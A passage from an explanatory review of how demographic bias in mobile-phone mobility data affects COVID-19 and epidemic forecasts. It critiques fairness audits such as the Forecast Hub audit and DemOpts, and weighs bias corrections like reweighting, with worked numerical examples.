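Researchers have also tested the effect of biased data by running the same epidemic model on two versions of the input. The largest contrast comes from China, where Liu, Holme and colleagues (2024), in *Nonrepresentativeness of Human Mobility Data and its Impact on Modeling Dynamics*, used records from 318 million mobile phone users in January and February 2020. People in their twenties and thirties made up 59% of adults travelling between cities but 36% of the adult population. People in their forties and fifties made up 36% of these travellers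 and 40% of the adult population, while people aged 60 or over made up about 5% and about 24%.

In a model with different contact rates between age groups, daily infections peaked at 521 per million people using the travellers' ages and 1,521 per million using the census ages. The two peaks were 46 days apart.

This large effect does not measure the error caused by missing phones. Nearly everyone aged 15 to 65 in China had a mobile phone, and the difference in ages arose mainly because young adults travel more. From the paper's description, the model also seems to apply the travellers' age mix to the whole population in which the virus spreads, whereas a forecaster would normally use it only for imported infections and take the residents' ages from the census. The researchers did not compare either version with reported cases. Forecasts one to four weeks ahead should differ less, because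 forecasters restart them from the latest case counts, while small differences build up for months in a single long simulation.

In *Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling*, Schlosser, Sekara and colleagues (2021) studied a gap in mobile operators' records from Sierra Leone, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Iraq, which locate a phone only when its owner calls or texts. If two people make the same trips, the one who uses the phone more will have more of them recorded. The operators divided their customers into five equal groups by spending on calls and texts, a rough measure of wealth. The richest fifth accounted for about half of all recorded trips and the poorest fifth for less than 5%.

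In Sierra Leone, trips by the richest fifth also connected more pairs of districts than trips by the poorest fifth (1,610 against 452), and a larger share of their trips were long. The difference in travel patterns remained when the researchers equalized the number of trips across groups.

They corrected the data in three steps:

- They resampled the trips so that each wealth group contributed equally.
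- They scaled up each district's trips to allow for people who were not the operator's customers.
- They estimated trips for districts with no data from population and distance, using the poorest group's travel as a guide.

They then simulated an epidemic on the original and corrected networks, with each infection causing 2.5 others at first. In Sierra Leone, the virus reached districts six days earlier on average with the corrected data, and up to 16 days earlier in some. On average, it arrived 2.7 days earlier in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 0.3 days later in Iraq. The national epidemic curves changed less. The districts with earlier arrivals were often remote and thinly populated, so anyone checking national totals would have missed much of the effect.

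Wealth bias may explain only part of these shifts. Scaling up the trips and filling in missing routes both add travel, which brings the virus to most places sooner regardless of the travellers' wealth. The correction assumes that rich and poor people make the same number of trips. Schlosser and colleagues support this assumption with research from Colombia and France, but if wealthier people in Sierra Leone travel more, the resampling overcorrects. They had no complete record of real journeys to check the corrected data against. *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread* cites earlier work in Kenya that found mobility estimates robust to unequal phone ownership, but ownership is only part of the problem when poorer owners also use their phones less.

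Even so, a six-day error could greatly affect a forecast of a new outbreak. At the growth rate in these simulations, early infections multiply about 4.5 times in six days, so a model that puts the virus's arrival six days too late would forecast less than a quarter of the true number of infections. Local case counts cannot correct this before the virus arrives. As in the two-region example, the error would matter less once the district had many cases of its own.

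## Whether forecasts are less accurate for some communities, and whether mobility data is the reason

Mobility data may make forecasts unfair because phone datasets under-record some groups, as Coston and colleagues found for older and non-white voters in North Carolina. This would make the mobility signal less accurate where many of those people live, and models that rely on the signal would then produce worse forecasts for those places.

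Bad mobility data doesn't necessarily make forecasts less accurate, because a model can give a noisy signal so little weight that it hardly affects the result. Forecasts for places with bad data can also be worse for reasons unrelated to phones. To blame mobility data, a researcher has to show that forecasts are less accurate for some communities and that the gap would be smaller if the same models ran without it. Vanessa Frias-Martinez of the University of Maryland co-wrote three studies of US counties that bear on this, but their findings seem to conflict on whether mobility data widens or narrows the gap.

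### What counts as equal accuracy

Error parity requires forecast errors to be equally large across groups. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub’s case prediction models* uses this standard because officials relied on case numbers to allocate hospital beds and decide on stay-at-home orders, so larger errors for a group could mean it got the wrong amount of help. Forecasts can meet this standard even if they are poor, as long as they are equally poor for every group.

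Whether forecasts appear less accurate for one community than another can depend on how error is measured. Suppose two counties have 100,000 residents each. One reports 100 cases against a forecast of 80, and the other reports 400 against a forecast of 320. Both forecasts are 20% too low, but the second county's error is four times as large when measured in cases per 100,000 residents (80 compared with 20).

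Small counties do badly on both measures because of chance. Even a forecaster who knew the exact risk of infection could not predict precisely how many people would test positive. If a county of 2,000 people expects four cases, the actual number will typically differ by about two, which is 50% of the expected figure or 100 per 100,000 residents. If a county of 200,000 expects 400 cases, the typical difference is about 20, which is 5% or 10 per 100,000. Forecasts for rural counties would therefore look worse even with perfect mobility data.

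### Two models built on SafeGraph's data

In *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, Erfani and Frias-Martinez tested two models that use SafeGraph data on trips between counties in 2020. One is a regression like that of Ilin and colleagues, which predicts case growth from average movement one, two and three weeks earlier. The other is an ARIMA model with movement from 21 days earlier as an extra input. They fitted both models separately for each county, refitted them every day, and forecast cases one and seven days ahead. The average error was 10–20% at one day and 30–40% at seven days.

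They then ranked the counties by error and compared this ranking with six county traits. The table gives the rank correlations for the seven-day forecasts. A positive correlation means that errors tended to be larger where the trait was more pronounced.

| County trait | Regression | ARIMA model |
|---|---|---|
| More rural | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Higher median age | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Larger population | −0.07 | −0.11 |
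| Higher income | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| More graduates | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| More smartphone owners | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Both models were more accurate in large, wealthy, young, well-educated and urban counties, but the differences are small. Rurality accounts for about 2% of the variation in the regression's error ranking and 4% of the ARIMA model's, and each of the other traits accounts for about 1% or less. The paper also says that the models do worse in Black communities, but none of the six traits measures race.

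Erfani and Frias-Martinez argue that if two different kinds of model show the same pattern, the cause is probably the data rather than the algorithm, and they attribute the pattern partly to bias in the mobility data. But the two models also share the same case counts, counties and error measure, a percentage error that is naturally larger where cases are few. Smartphone ownership is the trait most directly connected to who appears in the mobility data, yet it has a weaker link with errors than rurality does.

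The study doesn't include the same models without mobility data, but the Forecast Hub's naive baseline, which repeats the latest weekly count, is a partial substitute. In the Hub audit, the baseline's errors were 4.9% larger in small-town and rural counties than in large metropolitan ones, and 28.1% larger for Hispanic than for White populations. The audit uses a different error measure from the study and doesn't test income or education. Still, the baseline shows a rural gap without using mobility data, so the rural gap in the SafeGraph models doesn't necessarily come from SafeGraph data.

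### Where adding mobility data helped less

Abrar and colleagues compared each county's model with and without mobility data. They concluded that adding it improved accuracy less in counties with more Black, Hispanic, older or rural residents, and suggested that these groups are missing from the data.

To reach this conclusion, they took the counties where mobility data had raised the correlation between forecast and reported cases, and regressed the size of the gain on six county traits and every pairing of those traits. They ran 40 regressions, one for each combination of the ten mobility series, two kinds of model and two training windows. The table shows the number of regressions in which each trait had a statistically significant link with the gain, leaving out the pairings.

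| County trait | Smaller gain | Larger gain | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More residents over 65 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| More Hispanic residents | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| More residents of other non-white groups | 8 | 1 | 31 |
| More rural | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| More Black residents | 5 | 4 | 31 |
| Lower income | 3 | 9 | 28 |

Of the 240 results, 60 are significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance if no trait mattered. But seven of the ten series come from SafeGraph, so one pattern in its sample could appear in the table several times. The results are most consistent for age and for Hispanic residents, but three quarters of those results are not significant either.

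Whether mobility data improves forecast accuracy more or less for Black residents depends on the forecasting model. All five results showing a smaller gain come from linear regressions, and all four showing a larger gain come from ARIMA models. Both kinds of model used the same phone data, so phones missing from that data are unlikely to explain the results on their own.

The results for income mostly go against the hypothesis, because poorer counties tended to gain more from mobility data. Abrar and colleagues reply that low income had negative coefficients in some pairings, such as with a large Black or Hispanic population. Other pairings don't fit their explanation. In the ARIMA models with the long training window, the pairing of age and rurality has a significant positive coefficient for Apple's data and for three of SafeGraph's series, although old people in rural areas should be among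 the hardest to record.

The six traits and their pairings also explain very little of the variation in gains. In the ARIMA models with the long window, they account for less than 2% of it (R² from 0.007 to 0.018). The highest R² in any of the 40 regressions is 0.075. Abrar and colleagues acknowledge the low R² values and suggest that mask rules, mask wearing and transmission rates may also matter, but they had no county data on these.

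A more serious problem is that the analysis leaves out every county where mobility data didn't help. Suppose adding the data changes the correlation by −0.12, −0.06 and 0.09 in three rural counties, and by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in three urban ones. Among the counties that improved, the average gain is 0.09 in rural areas and 0.03 in urban ones, so mobility data seems to help rural areas more. But when all six counties are included, the correlation falls by an average of 0.03 in rural areas and rises by 0.03 in urban ones. Leaving out counties could also make a disadvantage look larger than it is. The results therefore can't show whether mobility data did more harm in counties with more older or Hispanic residents.

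Google's data seems less biased in this analysis, since no trait was significant in any of its linear regressions. But its 990 counties exclude most of the communities with the worst coverage, and the smaller sample makes any remaining pattern harder to detect.

Abrar and colleagues also argue that errors in the case counts cannot explain their results, because both versions of each model use the same counts. That rules out some explanations, but errors in the counts can still affect how much mobility data appears to improve a forecast. Suppose mobility data raises a forecast's correlation with true weekly infections from 0.60 to 0.70. If half the variation in reported cases is random noise, the correlations with reported cases are only 71% as large, at 0.42 and 0.49, and the gain falls from 0.10 to 0.07. A county with erratic testing would seem to benefit less from mobility data of the same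 quality.

### The Forecast Hub audit

The Hub audit covers far more models, scoring county forecasts by 36 models in 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022. For each forecast, the researchers averaged the pinball loss over the seven quantiles and divided it by the county's population. They related these errors to the county's racial and ethnic make-up, adjusting for the state, the share of residents over 65, some common health conditions, the stage of the pandemic, the forecast horizon, the type of model and whether the model used mobility data. A second analysis replaced race and ethnicity with how urban the county is.

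The main result for Hispanic residents is a factor of 1.216. The audit interprets this as a 21.6% larger error for every 1% increase in the Hispanic population relative to the White population. That can't be right, because the effect multiplies:

error = error in an all-White county × 1.216^(Hispanic share)

The Hispanic share almost certainly runs from 0 to 1, because on a scale from 0 to 100, a county that was 50% Hispanic would have errors 1.216⁵⁰ times as large as an all-White county, or more than 17,000 times. So 21.6% is the difference between an entirely Hispanic county and an entirely White one, and a ten-percentage-point difference in the Hispanic share means errors about 2% larger.

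The percentages also describe the square root of the loss, which the researchers used because a few errors were extremely large. When the root is 21.6% larger, the loss itself is about 48% larger (1.216² ≈ 1.48). The figures below are the audit's own and refer to the root.

| Compared with | Group | Models without mobility | Models with mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| White population | Hispanic | +31.2% | +18.5% |
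| White population | Black | +6.8% | −5.1% |
| White population | Asian | −64.9% | −42.9% |
| Large metropolitan counties | Small and medium metropolitan | +5.6% | +1.7% |
| Large metropolitan counties | Small-town and rural | +8.8% | +5.8% |

When two counties' Hispanic shares differ by 20 percentage points, a realistic gap, the more Hispanic county has errors 5.6% larger in models without mobility data and 3.5% larger in models with it. The Asian figures require more caution because the average county is only 1.5% Asian, so a figure for an entirely Asian county extrapolates far beyond the data.

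The gaps for Hispanic populations and rural areas were therefore larger in the models without mobility data, the opposite of what we would expect if phone data caused them. For Black populations, the gap reversed, from slightly larger errors than for White populations to slightly smaller ones.

A gap can narrow because errors fall in the disadvantaged places or because they rise elsewhere. Across all counties, mobility data reduced the root error by 0.4%. About 63% of US counties are small-town or rural, 23% small or medium metropolitan, and 14% large metropolitan. Combining these shares with the audit's figures suggests that models with mobility data had errors roughly 2% larger in large metropolitan counties, 1.5% smaller in small and medium metropolitan ones, and 0.6% smaller in small-town or rural ones. On this rough calculation, the rural gap narrowed mainly because errors rose in large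 metropolitan counties. By the same method, errors would be about 9% smaller in an all-Hispanic county and 1% larger in an all-White one, so the gap between Hispanic and White populations narrowed mostly because forecasts improved for Hispanic populations.

### Different teams, different models

The audit can't show how much of these differences mobility data caused, because no team submitted the same model with and without it. *Data-Driven Decision-Making for Societal Systems* (Abrar, 2026) lists the models: 19 that used mobility data, 12 that did not, four Hub ensembles that mixed both kinds, and the naive baseline.

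Five of the 19 are versions of one model from Columbia University that uses census data rather than phone records. Gaps in phone coverage could not have affected their forecasts, yet the audit counts them as evidence about mobility data.

All four deep-learning models used mobility data, and as a group they had a smaller rural gap than any other type of model (4.4%, compared with 9.7% for statistical models). This may be due to the mobility data, the neural networks themselves or the skill of the teams that built them. The audit adjusts for the average error of each type of model, but its comparison of models with and without mobility data doesn't account for the possibility that the racial gap differs by type for reasons other than mobility data.

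Timing may also affect the comparison, because teams joined and left the Hub on different dates. Suppose every model has a gap of 100% in summer 2020 and 10% afterwards, whatever data it uses. If models without mobility data made a third of their forecasts that summer, their average gap would be 40%. If models with mobility data made only a tenth of theirs then, their average gap would be 19%. Mobility data would appear to halve the gap even though it had no effect. The audit adjusts for the average error in each stage of the pandemic, but its mobility comparison doesn't account for changes in the gap from one stage to another.

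Individual models can also go against the average. The audit's dashboard divides a model's error in counties where Hispanic residents are the largest group by its error in counties where White residents are, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For one Iowa State University model that used mobility data, the median ratio was 1.59, and the ratio ranged from 1.17 to 4.77 across horizons and stages of the pandemic. A model from LUcompUncertLab, which did not use mobility data, had a median closer to parity, at 1.28, and a range of 1.23 to 1.33.

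Nearly all the audit's results are statistically significant, but this is weak support for them because the analysis treats about 1.5 million forecast errors (roughly 500 per county) as independent observations. Many of these errors come from different models forecasting the same county and week, so a sudden surge would make all those forecasts wrong together. For the comparison between models with and without mobility data, the more relevant sample size is 31 models, several of them from the same team.

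The audit also leaves out Florida because the federal health data lacked figures for it. More than a quarter of Floridians are Hispanic and about a fifth are over 65, so the audit excludes many people from both groups.

### How the gaps changed over time

If poor mobility data caused the gaps, they should be small one week ahead, when most of the infections behind the forecast cases have already happened, and larger at two weeks or more. The audit found the opposite:

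| Weeks ahead | Hispanic vs White population | Small-town and rural vs large metropolitan counties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +29.8% | +13.3% |
| 2 | +24.6% | +9.1% |
| 3 | +18.5% | +4.9% |
| 4 | +16.8% | +2.0% |

The researchers suggest that biased case data matters less at longer horizons because forecasting becomes harder everywhere. This is probably only part of the explanation. The root error grew by about 30% between one and four weeks. If irregular reporting had added the same amount to rural errors at every horizon, the rural gap would have shrunk from 13% to about 10%, but it fell to 2%.

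The gaps changed even more between stages of the pandemic:

| Period | Hispanic vs White | Black vs White | Small-town and rural vs large metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2020 | +102% | +113% | +12% |
| September 2020 to March 2021 | +37% | −7% | +11% |
| March to June 2021 | +11% | −16% | −4% |
| June to November 2021 | +16% | +15% | +12% |
| November 2021 to March 2022 | −8% | −43% | +2% |
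| March to June 2022 | 0% | −20% | −9% |
| June to October 2022 | +12% | +13% | +12% |

The gap for Black populations went from +113% in one period to −7% in the next. The make-up of the phone data would have had to change drastically to produce swings like this, but Li and colleagues' estimates of SafeGraph's racial bias changed by only several percentage points between years.

Differences in where the virus was spreading are a more plausible cause. The audit divides errors by population but doesn't adjust for the number of cases per resident. In the earlier example, a county with four times as many cases had four times the error per resident, although both forecasts were 20% too low. Because the audit takes the square root of the error, it would show twice the error for that county, a gap of 100%. If reported case rates in summer 2020 were about four times as high in Hispanic communities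 as in White ones, forecasts with the same percentage error in both would produce nearly all of the 102% gap. Comparing each model's error with the naive baseline's error for the same county and week would largely remove this effect.

### Cases that never reached the count

Researchers score all these forecasts against reported cases, which miss more infections in some communities than in others. The Hub audit cites evidence that some Latino communities had less access to testing and that rural areas tested fewer people. Either difference in testing could make forecasts less accurate for some communities, even if the mobility data had no flaws.

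The effect depends on whether testing finds a steady share of infections. Suppose two counties of equal population each have 1,000 infections, and testing finds half of them in one county and a fifth in the other. The counties report 500 and 200 cases. If both forecasts are 10% too low, the errors are 50 and 20 cases. On the audit's measure, the county with worse testing has the better forecast, because undetected infections don't count toward the error.

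A change in testing can cause a much larger error. If a new test site raised the share of infections detected in the second county from 20% to 30%, reported cases would rise from 200 to 300. A model that correctly predicted no growth in infections would then forecast 100 cases too few, with or without mobility data. Communities where testing started late or depended on temporary sites may have had more of these jumps.

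Smaller errors for Black or Asian populations could therefore have several causes. The audit suggests that data on these groups may be better or that the virus may spread among them in simpler ways. Their communities could also have had fewer infections per resident, or testing could have found a smaller share of those infections.

Hospital admissions depend less than case counts do on who seeks a test, and the researchers note that the results might change if county data on admissions or deaths were available.

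### From counties to people

None of the three studies measures how accurate forecasts are for a particular group of people. The Hub's forecasts give one total per county, and local health departments did not collect enough data on race for the audit to break down the errors by race. The audit's figures instead describe how errors vary with a county's demographic make-up.

An accurate forecast of a county's total cases can hide large errors for groups within the county. Suppose a county is half Hispanic and half White, and its health department divides a forecast of 200 cases equally between the two groups. If 150 Hispanic and 50 White residents test positive, an audit of the county total would show no error, but the department would have planned for a third fewer cases than occurred among Hispanic residents and twice as many as occurred among White residents.

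If counties with more Hispanic residents have larger forecast errors, the cause may be something else those counties share, such as large food plants where outbreaks start suddenly. White residents of those counties would get the same poor forecasts. Erfani and Frias-Martinez's result for age has the same limitation, because counties with a high median age are often small and rural too.

### Can both findings be right?

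The two studies that consider the effect of adding mobility data seem to contradict each other. Abrar and colleagues found smaller gains in counties with more Hispanic residents, while the Hub audit found smaller gaps between groups in models that used mobility data. If a group gains less from mobility data, the gap should usually widen. For example, if adding it lowers the error from 20 to 17 cases per 100,000 in mostly White counties and from 30 to 28 in mostly Hispanic ones, the gap grows from 50% to 65%.

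Both findings could be correct because they concern different models, periods and measures. Abrar and colleagues fitted simple models to one county at a time in 2020 and scored them by correlation, which is unaffected when a forecast is too low by the same proportion every week. The audit includes complex national models over more than two years and uses pinball loss, which penalises that error. A national model could also use mobility data from many counties to make up for a short or erratic case history in one of them, which a model fitted to a single county can't do.

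Abrar and colleagues' design isolates the effect of mobility data better, because nothing else differs between their two versions, but they include only counties that improved, which weakens that advantage. The audit includes the counties where forecasts went badly, apart from the largest 1% of errors, but it compares models that differ in much more than mobility data. Its clearest evidence on the cause is the gap of 31.2% for Hispanic populations in models without any mobility data. Biased phone records can't have produced that gap, although they could still have made some other models' forecasts worse.

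Both studies use race, age or rurality as a stand-in for coverage, even though SafeGraph published the number of phones in each area. Researchers could run one national model with and without mobility data in every county, then check whether the data improves forecasts less in counties with fewer recorded phones per resident. If the improvement shrank equally in White and Hispanic counties with the same coverage, missing phones would be a much more convincing explanation than they are now.

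## Ways to correct the bias and what they cost

A forecaster who suspects that phones missing from the mobility data make forecasts worse for some communities can correct the data, train the model differently, or drop the data where it doesn't help. Officials can also use the forecast unchanged and allow for its weaknesses when they decide where to send tests and supplies. Researchers have proposed corrections of each kind but have tested few of them on case forecasts.

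### Reweighting the phones

Reweighting makes each phone count for the number of residents it represents:

weight = residents in the group / phones recorded from the group

Suppose groups A and B in the earlier example each have 1,000 residents. A cut its trips by 50% and B by 10%, so the true cut was 30%. If the data include 100 phones from A and 50 from B, the unweighted estimate is (100 × 50 + 50 × 10) / 150 = 36.7%. Weighting each phone by the number of residents it represents (10 in A and 20 in B) gives an estimate of 30%.

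This stops working well when a group is nearly absent. If the data include only two phones from B, each gets a weight of 500, and half of the estimate depends on two people. A standard formula shows how much information remains:

effective number of phones = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here it gives 2,000² / (100 × 10² + 2 × 500²) = 7.8. The 102 phones are now about as informative as eight equally weighted ones, so the correction removes the bias but adds a lot of noise. If B has no phones, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

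Reweighting also fails when the people in the data behave differently from the rest of their group. Suppose the 50 phones from B belong to office workers who cut their trips by 40%, while B as a whole cut them by 10%. Weighting lowers the estimate only from 46.7% to 45%, but the true figure is 30%. If these office workers had cut their trips by 60%, weighting would have made the estimate worse, raising it from 53.3% to 55%.

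Forecasters often know where phone owners live but not which group they belong to. They then give each of the 150 phones the same weight, 2,000 / 150 = 13.3, and the estimate stays at 36.7%. Kang and colleagues scaled up SafeGraph's trip flows in this way, and *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) does the same for visits from each census tract. These area weights correct for differences in coverage between tracts, but not for uneven coverage of groups within a tract.

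### What the North Carolina auditors proposed

Coston and colleagues, who found that SafeGraph under-recorded older and non-white voters, suggest weights based on age and race. They only outline the idea, which Stanford HAI's summary describes as a potential "statistical counterweight", and leave the weights to future research. To apply them, a forecaster would need to know the age and race of a place's visitors, which Coston and colleagues knew only because voters appear on an official list. The researchers suggest that SafeGraph could estimate its users' demographics and publish adjusted counts, or disclose which apps supply its data. If a record came from Snapchat, for example, researchers could use what they know about Snapchat's users.

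Even good weights for age and race would leave most of the error at individual places. In the audit, phone counts and voters' age and race together explained only 20% of the variation in polling places' true rank by turnout.

The weights would also need regular updates, since Li and colleagues found that the direction of SafeGraph's racial bias changed between 2018 and 2020. But the audit is hard to repeat because polling places change with each election, no national database lists them, and matching them to voter files takes a lot of manual work. After dropping schools and doubtful matches, the auditors could use only 21% of North Carolina's polling places.

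### Newer corrections of phone data

In *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, Ferres and Gauvin (2026) combined weights with a statistical model, using 2016 call records from one mobile operator in Santiago, Chile. The usual assumption that phone data over-represent the rich would have been wrong here, because the richest of five income groups made up 31% of the population but only 14% of the users.

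Multilevel regression and poststratification first uses people's income group, gender and district to estimate how far they travel. For districts with few users, it relies partly on the pattern in the rest of the city, which reduces the noise that large weights would cause. It then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its census population. This correction lowered the estimated average travel radius from 24.2 to 20.2 kilometres.

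Most of that fall probably comes from how the model averages distances, not from correcting for missing people. Applying the census shares to the five groups' uncorrected averages gives about 24.9 kilometres, slightly more than the original figure, because the under-represented rich have the largest average. The model, however, averages logarithms of distance, which reduces the influence of people who travel far. Two people with radii of 5 and 45 kilometres have an ordinary average of 25, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 15. Ferres and Gauvin acknowledge that their comparison mixes this effect with the reweighting.

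The operator assigned each user to an income group using salary information, which most forecasters could not obtain. With only location data, the model made 47% of the correction that the full model made for the poorest group.

Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, try to correct for differences in behaviour as well. Their method, BePop, compares phone users' days with diaries from the American Time Use Survey and sorts both into four typical daily routines. The weight has three parts:

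weight = (population / phones) × (group's share of population / its share of phones) × (routine's share of the group's diaries / its share of the group's phones)

If half of a group's diaries show a day spent mostly at home but only a quarter of its phones do, the last part of the correction doubles the weight of that quarter.

Girardini and colleagues applied BePop to about 760,000 users in New York, Boston and Phoenix in early 2020. On average, it reduced the distance between the phone data and the diaries by 9.7%. The distance was 10.4% smaller than with weights for age and income alone, which implies that those simpler weights had not brought the phone data any closer to the diaries.

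It is unclear whether the improvement lasted into the pandemic. The only diaries available for Phoenix from May to August 2020 came from 51 people, and the estimated improvement was 0.6%, plus or minus 3.9 percentage points. The method also infers age and income from each user's home area, so it can still miss differences between neighbours.

The correction changes levels of movement more than it changes a mobility index. In New York, it raised the number of encounters at businesses by 24% before the lockdown and 18% during it. It would therefore lower an index measured against the pre-lockdown level by only about 5% (1.18 / 1.24 = 0.95). An index of travel distance would change by 1 to 3% in the three cities. Forecasters who use trip counts have more to gain from this kind of correction than those who use an index, but the study doesn't test case forecasts.

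*Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* proposes weighting the data by time of day, alongside other corrections. It tests the weights on a measure of economic segregation in 11 US cities, not on epidemic forecasts.

### DemOpts: a penalty for unequal errors

A forecaster can instead leave the data unchanged and train the model to make its errors more equal. In *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026) apply one such method, DemOpts, to a temporal fusion transformer, a neural network that combines time series with fixed facts about each place. Its inputs were past cases, SafeGraph's figures for trips into each county, and the county's racial and ethnic make-up. The data ran from 18 March to 30 November 2020, with 207 days for training and 49 for testing. The forecasts were for 1 to 50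 days ahead, so the results mix horizons of up to four weeks with longer ones.

During training, DemOpts repeats these steps:

1. The network makes forecasts for a batch of data, and the program calculates their pinball losses, averaged over seven quantiles.
2. A regression relates the losses to each county's shares of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White residents, and to the forecast horizon.
3. For every group with a statistically significant coefficient (p < 0.005), the program increases each county's loss.
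4. The network adjusts its parameters to reduce the increased losses.

The increase in step 3 is:

adjusted loss = loss + Σ |coefficient| × group's share of the county × loss

If a county is 60% Hispanic and has a loss of 2, and the Hispanic coefficient is 0.5, the adjusted loss is 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 2.6, so errors in that county count 30% more in training.

Because the formula ignores the coefficient's sign, a coefficient of −0.5 would have the same effect as 0.5. The pseudocode in *DemOpts* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that training treats the coefficients as fixed numbers. If so, training also gives extra weight to groups whose forecasts are already better than average.

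To measure fairness, the researchers labelled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group and averaged the losses per 1,000 residents. They compared DemOpts with the same network without correction and with three existing corrections. Two of these, the group and individual corrections, penalise overestimates. The third, the sufficiency correction, trains separate networks for each group alongside a shared one.

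| Largest group (number of counties) | No correction | Group | Individual | Sufficiency | DemOpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian (6) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.74 |
| Black (127) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Hispanic (126) | 2.78 | 3.13 | 2.95 | 2.78 | 3.60 |
| White (2,825) | 2.55 | 2.99 | 2.96 | 2.54 | 3.19 |

DemOpts made forecasts worse for every group. Errors more than tripled in Asian counties and rose by 69% in Black counties, 29% in Hispanic counties and 25% in White counties. The average error, weighted by the number of counties in each group, rose by about 26%.

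Relative to the error for White counties, the errors for Asian and Black counties became more equal. Asian counties went from 81% below the White figure to 45% below, and Black counties went from 76% below to 68% below. These groups already had the most accurate forecasts, and the relative gaps narrowed because their forecasts got worse. Hispanic counties, the only group with larger errors than White counties, went from 9% above the White figure to about 13% above. The absolute gap between Black and White counties also widened, from 1.95 to 2.18.

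The researchers also tested whether the differences between groups were statistically significant. DemOpts was the only correction that removed any significant differences, those between Asian and White counties and between Asian and Hispanic counties. This is weak evidence of equal accuracy, because with only six Asian counties, even a large difference can fail to reach significance.

Awasthi and colleagues describe the higher errors as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They report that DemOpts brought Asian and Black counties 69.4% and 23% closer to parity than the next-best method. Those figures match the results in the 2024 version, but the results in the 2026 paper give 44% and 11%.

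A correction should reduce errors in the counties with the worst forecasts, and DemOpts did not do that for Hispanic counties. Equalising errors is not enough, because a health department could do that more simply by adding random numbers to its best forecasts, without improving the forecast for any county.

DemOpts doesn't specifically target mobility bias either. Its penalty depends on race and forecast error, so two counties with the same racial make-up and the same errors get the same treatment even if one has ten times as many recorded phones per resident. The errors could come from missing phones, erratic testing or a sudden outbreak, and the method can be used without knowing which. But the study doesn't include a version without mobility data, so it doesn't show how much of the inequality came from those data.

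### Using mobility data only where it has helped

A simpler option is to run a case-only model and one that adds mobility data in every area, then use the mobility version only where it has been more accurate on past dates. This could protect poorly covered areas from harm without requiring data on race or income.

Some areas will pass by chance. Suppose mobility data is useless in all 3,000 counties, but after eight weekly forecasts the measured gain in each county has a standard error of ten percentage points. About 1,500 counties will seem to have benefited, with an average gain of eight percentage points, but over the next eight weeks their average gain will be about zero.

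A stricter rule could require a gain of at least two standard errors (20%). Only about 70 counties would then pass by chance. But if mobility data really improved forecasts by 3% everywhere, each county would have only a 4% chance of passing. Raising that chance to about 84% would require a standard error of about one percentage point, which would take some 15 years of weekly forecasts. Pooling results from similar counties would be faster, although counties that share a wave add less information than the same number of independent counties.

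A model's past accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it will forecast cases. Lopez and colleagues describe a trained ensemble, run by the Forecast Hub from February 2021, that selected and weighted models by their past performance. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports that trained ensembles did well for deaths, where the models performed consistently, but were less accurate for cases, where the models' skill varied from week to week. The benefit of mobility data was also inconsistent in 2020, when it improved US county forecasts from mid-June to mid-August and then stopped helping.

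Averaging the two versions' forecasts avoids having to choose between them. If a county reports 100 cases and the two versions forecast 80 and 110, their average of 95 is closer than either. When both err in the same direction, the average is still closer than the worse forecast.

Selective use of mobility data can also widen the gap in forecast accuracy between communities without making any forecast worse, when only well-covered counties benefit from the data. Requiring equal errors across communities would rule out this improvement.

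### Reporting errors and using local knowledge

Forecasters could publish the error for each community next to the average error. Suppose mobility data lowers the error from 20 to 17 in 900 mostly White counties and raises it from 30 to 33 in 100 mostly Hispanic ones. The average error falls by 11%, from 21 to 18.6, even though the error in the Hispanic counties rises by 10%. Reporting only the ratio between groups would hide other failures, as DemOpts shows. A useful report would therefore give each group's error with and without mobility data, and the number of counties in the group.

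Checking past forecasts for bias costs little because it needs only the forecasts, reported cases and census figures. The check doesn't improve a forecast by itself, but it shows officials where to rely on the forecast less.

Coston and colleagues recommend combining phone data with other information, including prior knowledge, when allocating resources. *Evaluation of Allocation Schemes of COVID-19 Testing Resources* (Chugg, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of what local knowledge can add. It compared three methods, none using mobility data, for choosing where community health workers in East San Jose, California, should offer door-to-door tests between December 2020 and February 2021.

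| How the team chose streets | Visits that led to a test | Tests that were positive |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers' local knowledge | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| Highest plausible share of positive tests | 23.4% | 10.8% |
| Most recent cases per resident | 10.7% | 2.6% |

Uncertainty sampling, the method in the middle row, ranks areas by the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of tests that are positive. An area with one positive in ten tests has an upper limit of about 45%, while one with 20 positives in 100 has a limit of about 29%, so the area with fewer tests gets priority. Ranking by phone counts does the opposite, because a place ranks lower when phones are missing from its data.

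Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 3.2 infections found per 100 visits with local knowledge, 2.5 with uncertainty sampling and 0.3 with recent cases. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, since they are based on 23 and 21 positive tests. But both methods clearly did better than sending teams to the streets with the most reported cases. The programme also reached people that nearby testing sites missed. Latino residents made up 88% of those tested at home, compared with 49% and 31% at the two closest sites.

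Local knowledge also has gaps. The health workers were community leaders in a largely Latino area, and they might have overlooked people outside their networks more easily. The study covered only three postcodes, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work across a whole state.

### The cost of data and privacy

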